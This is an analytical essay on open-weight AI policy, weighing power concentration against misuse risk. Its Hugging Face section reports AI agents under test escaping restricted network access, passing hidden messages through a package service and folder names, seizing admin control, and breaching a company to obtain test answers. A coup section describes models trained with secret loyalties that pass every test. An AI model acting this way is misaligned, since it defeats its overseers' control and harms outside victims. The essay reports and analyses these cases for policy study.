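| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

The last row applies to people who want to run a model on their own equipment. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. These users are the best protected if a company or government withdraws access, but their models are the furthest behind.

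A ratio of 2 does not mean twice as much power, though. Many tasks need only a certain level of ability, and a hospital summarising patient notes gains little from a model that can also prove theorems. In other cases, a small difference in general ability may decide the outcome. K3 took control of the target for none of the 41 browser flaws, and a ratio can't express the difference between none and about half.

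These estimates also start from the day a closed model reaches customers. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and its data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system listed as unreleased. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model, Astra, that posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a four-month public lag becomes a seven-month lag behind the company's own staff. With capability doubling every four months, the capability ratio rises from 2 to 3.4.

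If the company never sells the model, outsiders cannot measure the lag or use the model for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic claims that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little to K3. If Anthropic is right, part of open models' progress depends on closed developers selling their best models, and a developer that kept its best model to itself would soon extend its lead.

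A company that holds a model back gives up the revenue from selling it. But if the model can do much of the research needed to build its successor, the company may gain more by using it than by selling it.

### The hardware

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Most of it is 896 "experts", groups of weights that specialise during training, and it uses only 16 of them for each token. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the cloud company Hyperstack, explains that this keeps computation low but doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the next token may use any expert. An Nvidia H100 processor, the standard for AI a few years ago, holds 80 gigabytes, so Hyperstack spread K3 over 32 of them in four machines. The system cost $64 an hour and could handle at most 49 requests at a time.

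Newer processors hold more, and eight B300s are enough for K3. Spheron (2026), another cloud vendor, offered a machine with eight of them at $53.92 an hour in November. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its makers' guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends at least eight processors of a similar type, and several machines for a busy service.

Running K3 all year at the two cloud prices would cost about $560,000 and $470,000, roughly three times the cost of the server for a mid-sized model in the earlier example of a customer deciding whether to leave a closed vendor. Both are "spot" prices, which are low because the vendor can take the machines back when it needs them, so a customer who wanted protection against losing access would have to pay more.

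Most users will instead pay a hosting company by the token. OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers as soon as the weights were out, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, so there was little price competition at first. The licence also requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to reach an agreement with Moonshot before they use the model commercially, which leaves Moonshot some control over the large hosts that most people would use. TechInformed notes that such conditions do not apply to internal use, so a bank could run K3 for its own staff without an agreement.

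Dario Amodei thinks the need for hardware undermines much of the case for open weights as a check on power. On 15 August 2026, he replied publicly to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused Anthropic of wanting a future in which only it and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because models improve with more computing power. He accepted that open weights "do help some with this", but said they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", meaning mainly the frontier developers and perhaps hardware makers.

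The number of copies an organisation can run illustrates his point. If each copy of K3 needs 32 processors, a university with 320 processors can run 10 copies, while a company with 320,000 can run 10,000. The company can therefore do a thousand times as much work with the same weights. More computing also makes up for some lack of skill. K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. If that was its true success rate and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success, and thirty would give about a 96% chance.

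David Sacks replied that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". The reply is mostly a slogan, but a good argument supports it. The company with the most chips can run the most copies of K3, but it lacks a closed vendor's control over users, because it cannot stop other hosts from running the model or change the version their customers use. Seven hosts that depend on similar hardware are still better than a single vendor, because a customer mistreated by one can switch to another.

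Both men are partly right, because they are talking about different kinds of power. Open weights take away a developer's control over access to a model, and Amodei's point about chips does little to change that. But open weights don't give anyone the capacity to use the model on the scale of a frontier developer, and hosts have to obey the governments of the countries where their machines are. Downloadable models alone were evidently not enough to reassure the British government, which worried after the June order against Anthropic that it could lose access to American models. Kahn reports that it pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware as well as a £500 million fund for AI of its own.

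Amodei has a commercial interest in the dispute, since open models compete with Anthropic's. But Konwinski, who strongly opposes concentrated power in AI, also writes that access to frontier-scale computing is increasingly scarce, so the claim does not depend on Amodei's word. Konwinski concludes that researchers should have more computing capacity, while Amodei concludes that rules should constrain frontier developers but leave room for open models.

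### Why companies release weights, and why they stop

Companies release weights because it serves their interests. Interconnects argues that most Chinese laboratories, like Anthropic and OpenAI, want to build the best model they can. The Chinese laboratories began publishing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from software companies around San Francisco.

A shortage of chips is another reason for open release. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that American export controls make open release more attractive to companies in this position. If they publish the weights, other firms will run the model on their own machines, and it can spread much further than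 it could on the developer's machines alone. The developer can still sell subscriptions and access to its own service.

These reasons are strongest for a company that is behind. A company that already has a famous model, enough chips and many paying customers has less to gain from giving its work away. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed.

Meta is the best-known company to have changed course. In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama would not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April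 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's service. Safety may have been a real reason for the change, but a company also has less reason to publish a model it could sell, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

Developers can also restrict new models without closing them completely. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, required only that very large products display the model's name. A year later, the licence for the much stronger K3 also required large hosting businesses to reach an agreement with the company.

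Competition can also push developers toward openness. Alibaba had kept its largest models closed, but a few days after K3's launch it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, expects Chinese and smaller American developers to put more pressure on the leading companies to release better open models.

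The strongest open models also depend on decisions in Beijing. In July, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. Interconnects takes this as a sign that Chinese officials do not see serious danger in current models, and believes they would step in if they measured any. People who want open weights as protection against American companies or an American president therefore rely, at least for the best models, on the continued approval of another very powerful government. The US government has also considered several measures that would make Chinese models harder to use in America.

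If releases stopped, existing open models would keep working, but they would fall another month behind closed models every month. After a year, a four-month lag would become 16 months. If capabilities doubled every four months, closed models would go from twice as capable as open ones to 16 times as capable. Users could improve the old models somewhat with further training, but not enough to keep up for long.

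### Would open weights stop a seizure of power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the gravest form of concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this need and let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy.

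In one of the paper's scenarios, a head of government or a military commander replaces people with AI systems loyal only to him. Open weights would do very little to prevent this, and might even make it easier, because he would not have to risk a vendor refusing him. He might not need the best model either, since one a few months old might be obedient and competent enough. Limits on what military systems may do, and legislators able to enforce them, would help far more.

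In another scenario, someone inside an AI company gives a model a secret loyalty, training it to pass every test and then obey him once an army has adopted it. Open weights could help only indirectly. Independent researchers can practise finding hidden loyalties in open models, and more people could inspect the army's model if it were open. They might still miss a well-hidden loyalty among trillions of numbers, and if the army bought a closed model, most of them couldn't inspect it.

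The hedge is most relevant to a third danger, in which a few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking. If everyone else has models only four months behind, those few have a much smaller advantage than a monopoly on AI would give them. But a four-month lead could be large if AI had begun to speed up its own development. If capability doubled every month, their models would be 16 times as capable as everyone else's, and if it doubled every half month, 256 times. A coup can also be over in days, before the next open model comes out.

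Supporters of open weights have two good replies. First, the plotters would need an advantage over whatever their opponents had already prepared, and opponents who had used good open models for years might have fixed much of their software and learned to check official claims themselves. Second, open models may shorten the lead. Interconnects accepts Dean Ball's argument that open models slow progress at the frontier, but welcomes this because it gives society more time to prepare and no single company has as much say.

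The second reply is more persuasive for companies than for governments, which can pay for a secret military model out of taxes.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose a more direct remedy, in which developers share frontier systems with several independent parties and governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Courts, legislators and opposition parties with access to the newest model would not lag behind the frontier. But the people in power could cut off that access when it mattered most. They could not easily take back an older open model that thousands of organisations had already copied, so the two forms of protection work best together.

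Open weights alone would probably not stop a determined government from concentrating power if it had an AI lead of several months, control of the army and far more chips than its opponents. They could make this harder, particularly for a company without an army, and leave opponents with useful tools afterwards.

### Who owns the machines

Even if open models caught up completely and hosts sold access to them at cost, the same companies would still own the chips and data centres and receive most of the income from them. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a similar criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that openness can bring transparency and let people reuse and extend models, but argue that it does not by itself break up concentrated power in the industry, because a few large companies control so much of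 what it takes to build and run AI.

This matters most if AI comes to do a large share of paid work. An office worker who loses her job to an AI system can download a model as good as the one that replaced her, but that would not replace her wages. Her former employer can run the model on thousands of processors and keep what it saves on wages. Open weights would reduce the model developer's share of those savings, and some of the benefit might reach customers as lower prices. But open weights would not replace the influence that workers have because employers and governments need them.

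The criticism is fair, but it does not justify restricting open models. Restrictions would leave ownership just as concentrated and give the largest developers more control over access. Safety tests and audits for frontier developers would not change who owns the machines either. Anyone who worries mainly about ownership will need other policies, such as taxes on AI profits, competition law or publicly owned computing capacity, whichever kind of regulation comes first.

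## What an open release adds to the risk of misuse and loss of control

Releasing a model's weights protects people against its developer because the developer loses control of the model. Most of the added danger has the same cause, since a criminal who downloads the model becomes as independent of the developer as a hospital does. The size of that danger depends on what the developer's control would have prevented and on what the criminal could have done without the model.

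### What a developer gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published a few months later. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not take those copies back.

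A developer who releases a model's weights loses other controls besides recall. The developer of a closed model can monitor and block accounts, ask customers for proof of identity, and correct a fault for everyone at once. A publisher of weights can supply filters with the model, but anyone who runs it can leave them out, and fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

A criminal doesn't need the skill to remove these safeguards, because other people have already removed them and shared the altered models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report thousands of such models on Hugging Face, the main platform for open models, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the danger of misuse of the very largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since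 few others can run or retrain them. But that barrier is lower than it seems, because anyone can rent enough hardware to run Kimi K3 for around $60 an hour.

A developer can keep its controls a little longer by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. This gives the developer time to find faults before publication, but if the developer finds another fault afterward, it can't correct the copies that already exist.

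### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss assessment

Much of what a model could teach a criminal is already in textbooks, on websites or in other models. Researchers therefore try to estimate a release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term causes most of the difficulty. Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons can mislead because a shared baseline is hard to establish. A new open model may add little risk if criminals already have a similar open model, but a lot if their only alternative is a closed model with good filters.

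Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing deliberately corrupted versions before release. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asks whether an attacker could modify the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asks whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

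*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then trained versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology, they also compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

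| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
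| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | No comparison |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach High, and Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small. The comparison with other open models may overstate what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not modify those models in the same way. In biology, they also compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could get by evading o3's safeguards. If those safeguards worked even moderately well, attackers could get less from o3 than its scores suggest, so this comparison may understate what gpt-oss added.

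OpenAI also judged its own product, and Özcan and colleagues object that it did so without outside oversight and compared gpt-oss with "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks but presented no comparable evaluations.

The more serious problem seems to be that the baseline for judging marginal risk rises with each release. Suppose each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Every developer can truthfully say that its release added little, yet after ten releases the best open model has gained 20 points. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers consider a release's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

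### Biology

High test scores don't prove that a model can help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, in a trial of 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

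Four people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. But the trial was too small to rule one out, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

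Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. About 69% of the people with AI grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of those without it, and people with AI generally got further through each task. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

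The participants used closed models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. That makes the trial relevant to open models, which users can also run without filters. But if open models are only about four months behind closed ones, the best open models of late 2026 are probably much better than any the participants used. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

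Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They studied novices, and a trained biologist could write better questions and recognise wrong answers. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The result is reassuring about models that are now old, but it can't show that a new model is safe to publish. Developers are finding this harder to show by any method. Zhang reports that in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In the same month, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The developer of a closed model can release it despite some doubt, watch what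 happens and withdraw it if necessary, but a developer that publishes weights can't withdraw them, so it has to judge the risk correctly before release.

### Hacking and abusive images

Open models have improved quickly at hacking. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss could not complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. A year later, in the British and American government tests, Kimi K3 completed about half of a simulated attack on average. The results are not directly comparable because the networks were different, but they fit the shorter lag in hacking that AISI found.

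AISI warns that a shorter lag between closed and open models gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, The Decoder reports. If a dangerous skill appears first in a closed model, the developer can offer it to selected defenders and try to keep it from everyone else. Once an open model has the same skill, criminals can use it too. With a lag of six months, software companies have about six months to find and repair the flaws that the new models can exploit. AISI's tests measure what models can do, not how many successful attacks open weights have caused.

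The evidence of actual harm is clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The operator of a closed generator can block such requests and close the user's account, so open releases have almost certainly made this crime easier.

### Attackers and defenders

The July industry letter argues that broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. This argument has some merit, especially in cybersecurity. A company can run an open model on its own systems, adapt it to its own software and search for weaknesses without showing its code to anyone or waiting for a closed vendor's approval.

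Zhang doubts that defenders will benefit more than attackers. A defender has to protect against every possible attack, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Defenders also can't fully trust unreliable AI tools with important systems, whereas a failed attempt often does an attacker little harm. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

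Amodei disputes the letter's claim about defenders in a reply published by Anthropic, using biology as his example. He worries that capable models may let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

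The difference in time is a strong argument, because giving more people the model would do little to remove it. A software company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days, although many organisations are slow to install it. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people to deliver it, and AI can speed up only part of that work. But Amodei's argument depends on a model being able to get an attacker through the laboratory work, and the trial of novices suggests that this was still very hard in 2025. The main uncertainty is how far that finding holds for newer models, or for people with training.

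Amodei wants rigorous testing before release. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they can't easily measure how fast hospitals will repair their computers or how soon a country could produce a vaccine. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore makes a society's ability to withstand harm part of the release decision, so the same model could be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another. But a publisher can't release weights only to well-prepared countries, and if the danger is a pandemic, the least prepared countries may matter most to the decision.

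### Why a safe verdict may not last

A test before release measures what people can do with a model at that time. Later, they may find better ways to train it, connect it to better tools or let it work longer on a problem. Casper and colleagues call the abilities these changes could bring out "capability overhangs". They cite 2025 research in which a little extra training and longer reasoning made an existing model much more capable than its standard test results suggested. A model can therefore gain dangerous abilities without its original developer doing anything.

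When a new testing method appears, the developer of a closed model can test the model again and restrict it if the results are bad. A developer that has published the weights can also run the new test, but if it finds the model is dangerous, it can't restrict the copies people have already downloaded.

While developers keep publishing open models, improving an old one probably adds little risk, because a newer and better open model will usually be available by the time the work is done. If governments stopped new releases, the models already in circulation would become the best ones available to criminals, and people would have more reason to improve them. A restriction would therefore prevent less harm than one would estimate by comparing new and old models on the day it took effect.

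Open release could also make it harder to correct a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. When a closed system misbehaves, its developer can at least try to shut down every copy, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. No one can do this for an open model running on thousands of machines in many countries. Some of its users will take no precautions, and a few may deliberately remove its safeguards.

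The evidence that open release adds to the risk of loss of control is much weaker than the evidence that it adds to misuse. The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of added risks and cites a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The most capable systems, which would presumably be the hardest to control, are still closed. Their developers might also discover a problem some months before it appears in open models, although this wouldn't help much unless they told others. Open weights also help, because independent researchers can study how models go wrong. DeepSeek R1, for example, allowed outsiders to do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

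The risk of losing control of an open model deserves attention even though the evidence for it is weak today. If a future open model proved uncontrollable, its publisher could do almost nothing about the copies.

### Safeguards that survive release

If developers could build safeguards that users cannot remove, openness and safety would conflict much less. Researchers have tried training finished models to forget dangerous knowledge or resist later changes. Casper and colleagues find that independent testers have generally undone even the best of these defences with fairly little further training. A defence that lasts ten times as long may still cost an attacker only tens of dollars to defeat.

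Keeping the dangerous knowledge out from the start works better. In 2025, researchers from the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and AISI trained a model on text from which they had removed hazardous biology. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said that even after further training the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" (University of Oxford, 2025). That was a little too strong, because Casper and colleagues later noted that the model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model with web access might find such material itself.

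How well filtering works also depends heavily on how a developer does it. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. And filtering too much would remove knowledge that doctors and researchers need.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes keeping dangerous knowledge in a model but storing it separately. The method, GRAM, adds small modules to every layer of the model, one for each dangerous subject. The virology module learns from every training text about viruses, while the rest of the model learns from only some of them, so knowledge of virology collects mostly in that module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep it in a version for trusted laboratories. With four modules,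 one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

To see how much a model had forgotten, the researchers compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict a text equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means that the model performs as well on the subject as the ordinary model. In an experiment with children's stories, subjects whose modules remained in place averaged 0.95. When the researchers removed the module for stories about deadlines, the ratio for those stories was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them. Neither ratio is zero, because general knowledge of English helps with any story.

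The method also worked with virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Developers can't label every text correctly, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only half the data labelled. The average ratio for removed subjects was then 0.60 with GRAM but 0.85 with filtering, which had let the unlabelled texts through.

These results are promising, but they come from models much smaller than the leading ones. The largest had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The researchers also tested only a weak attacker, who tried to recover the removed knowledge by training the model on about half a million tokens of text on the subject. They expect a stronger attacker to recover some of it, and the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests had a budget of at least a million dollars. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research,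 says the company has not used GRAM in any of its products and may never do so.

GRAM has to be part of a model's training from the beginning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes REX, a method for models that already exist. REX moves dangerous knowledge into newly added parts of the model, then removes those parts before release. Some of the knowledge stays in the rest of the model, so REX needs a further step to remove it.

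Neither method solves the problem of knowledge that is useful for both good and bad purposes. Both repairing a program and attacking it start with finding a flaw, so a model that can't help attackers may not help defenders much either. Roland and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be impossible to separate the two uses cleanly.

Removable modules would also limit what open weights can do as a hedge, because the developer would keep the complete model and release one with parts missing. A school or a small business might never notice. But people who feared that a government or company would use AI to attack their computers would have to ask the developer for the cybersecurity module, and the developer could refuse.

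## The case for regulating frontier developers first

Someone can accept that open releases add to the risk of misuse and still think governments should deal with the largest closed developers first. Pieced together from open letters, essays and officials' remarks, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. New dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of the best-funded closed developers.
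2. Adequate rules do not yet bind those developers.
3. Until such rules exist, open weights are among the few checks on them.
4. Restricting open weights first would remove that check, give the developers more revenue and influence, and weaken their reasons to accept rules.
5. Restrictions on open weights should therefore wait until the rules are in place.

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if open releases would do less harm before frontier developers are regulated than losing the check on concentrated power would. Supporters of the argument rarely state this assumption. Someone who rejects it could accept all four premises and still want restrictions now.

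### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an AI system ran from start to finish, taking many thousands of actions over a weekend. When the company published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

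OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the break-in, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

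The trouble had begun two months earlier. The agents were supposed to have little or no internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. In its later technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that needed a file it could not reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes, and agents came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity made the service unavailable, and engineers discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents started passing messages again, this time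 in folder names.

Over the following days, the agents found another way out, collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and got into the company's live systems. They ran code on 41 of the server workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The vendor's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the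 model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that American models had attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped to defend it.

The incident proves that a leading closed developer can lose control of its models and miss the signs for weeks. It also fits the claim that new dangers appear first in closed models, since nobody outside OpenAI had the prototype. But a single incident can't show how often this happens, or that developers of open models are more careful. A smaller company might not have discovered that its agents were responsible.

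The defence is also weaker evidence for open weights than their supporters might hope. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on closed ones. OpenAI has since added the company to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models' hacking skills. If Hugging Face had been in the programme beforehand, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. Still, a vendor has to decide in advance whom to trust, and it is unlikely to think of every small company that might be attacked.

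The break-in happened during a test, and the main model was not for sale, so a law that only required frontier developers to test models before release would have done little to prevent it. A useful law would have to cover how developers secure their own tests and what they do with models they don't release.

If dangers do appear first in closed models, governments get some warning before the same abilities become free to download. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a LessWrong post from the time of Meta's Llama 2, makes this argument against banning open models in advance. Its scenario has a two-year lag, which was reasonable when Llama 2 was slightly worse than a closed model released 20 months earlier. For hacking abilities, the lag is now more like four to seven months, and few legislatures can write and pass a law in that time. The warning is still useful, but mostly to governments that have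 already prepared a response.

### How far the law binds frontier developers

An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the US government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, but companies take part voluntarily. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration did not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained that companies needed "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House".

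The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought it had similar capabilities to Anthropic's models. The government therefore already exercises some control over frontier developers, but without a law that sets out in advance what developers must do and that officials must follow too.

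California and New York have gone further than Washington in passing AI laws, but the industry helped shape them. In an article posted by Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, OpenAI's Chris Lehane says the company's lobbyists were particularly successful in shaping both laws through the states' governors. He describes the governors as sensitive to the risk that a strict law would cost their states income from AI. A spokesperson for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that no single stakeholder engineers his decisions.

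The second premise therefore seems right for the United States, at least as of summer 2026. Its weak point is that people may disagree about what counts as "adequate". OpenAI might consider a duty to publish a safety plan adequate, while someone who had read its account of the Hugging Face incident might want on-site inspectors.

### What open weights check

*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed by Xu and Nathan Lambert, calls open models "the only counterweight" to a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI for start-ups, universities and businesses that want alternatives. This is too strong. Google also sells closed models, courts can hear complaints, and the government has shown that it can stop a product within hours. But these checks are slow or arbitrary, or consist of companies much like the ones they are supposed to check, so open weights do add something.

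More seriously, the argument shifts between two kinds of problem. The Hugging Face incident was a failure inside a laboratory, while open weights mainly limit what a developer can do to its customers. GLM-5.2 helped the victim of the attack, but it did nothing to make OpenAI secure its tests, and customers who switch to an open model because of high prices don't make the laboratory safer.

Competition may even reduce safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see reasons to slow down but are afraid to do so alone. A cheap open model a few months behind theirs gives them another reason to hurry. The third premise is therefore much better supported for market power and control over access than for safety.

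### Revenue and the risk of catastrophe

In July, nearly 200 American start-ups, including Y Combinator and Proton, made a commercial version of the fourth premise. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports their warning that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and give Anthropic the market. The start-ups are hardly neutral, since they buy AI and want it cheap. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome".

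Open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens in June. If all of those tokens moved to closed models at the average closed price, closed developers' revenue from Vercel's customers would rise by about 41% (29 ÷ 71). That is close to an upper limit at current prices, because customers would drop many tasks that are worth doing only when tokens are cheap. If a tenth of the open tokens moved, revenue would rise by about 4%. These rough estimates leave out the price increases that closed vendors could make once the cheap alternative was gone.

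The extra revenue matters to people whose main fear is that AI could kill everyone. If the danger comes mostly from well-funded companies training ever more powerful models, shutting down their cheaper competitors gives them more money for that training, so a safety measure could increase the risk of extinction. A government could produce the same result without a ban by making publishers liable for every harm anyone causes with their models, since few would publish on those terms.

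This argument depends heavily on where the danger comes from. Someone who expects a catastrophe from a terrorist with a downloaded model will draw the opposite conclusion. The argument also assumes that money limits frontier developers, though in the short run they may be short of chips and electricity instead. But it is consistent with Dean Ball's complaint that open models discourage investment in the frontier, which someone who fears the frontier should see as a benefit.

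### Capture and the lobbying reports

David Sacks warns of regulatory capture by the two leading closed developers. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that they "want the government to eliminate their open source competition".

A company can profit from a rule that also applies to it. Suppose a law requires $5 million of safety tests for each model. A developer with billions in revenue could easily pay for them, but a university would stop publishing models. A reader of *Thoughts on open source AI* raised the same objection to its proposal that developers evaluate models for new dangers before publishing them. Thousands of people adapt open models, and hardly any of them could pay for a serious evaluation, so the requirement would amount to a ban for everyone except the largest companies. Exempting small models would solve much of this problem, but not for a university or start-up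 that wants to publish a large one.

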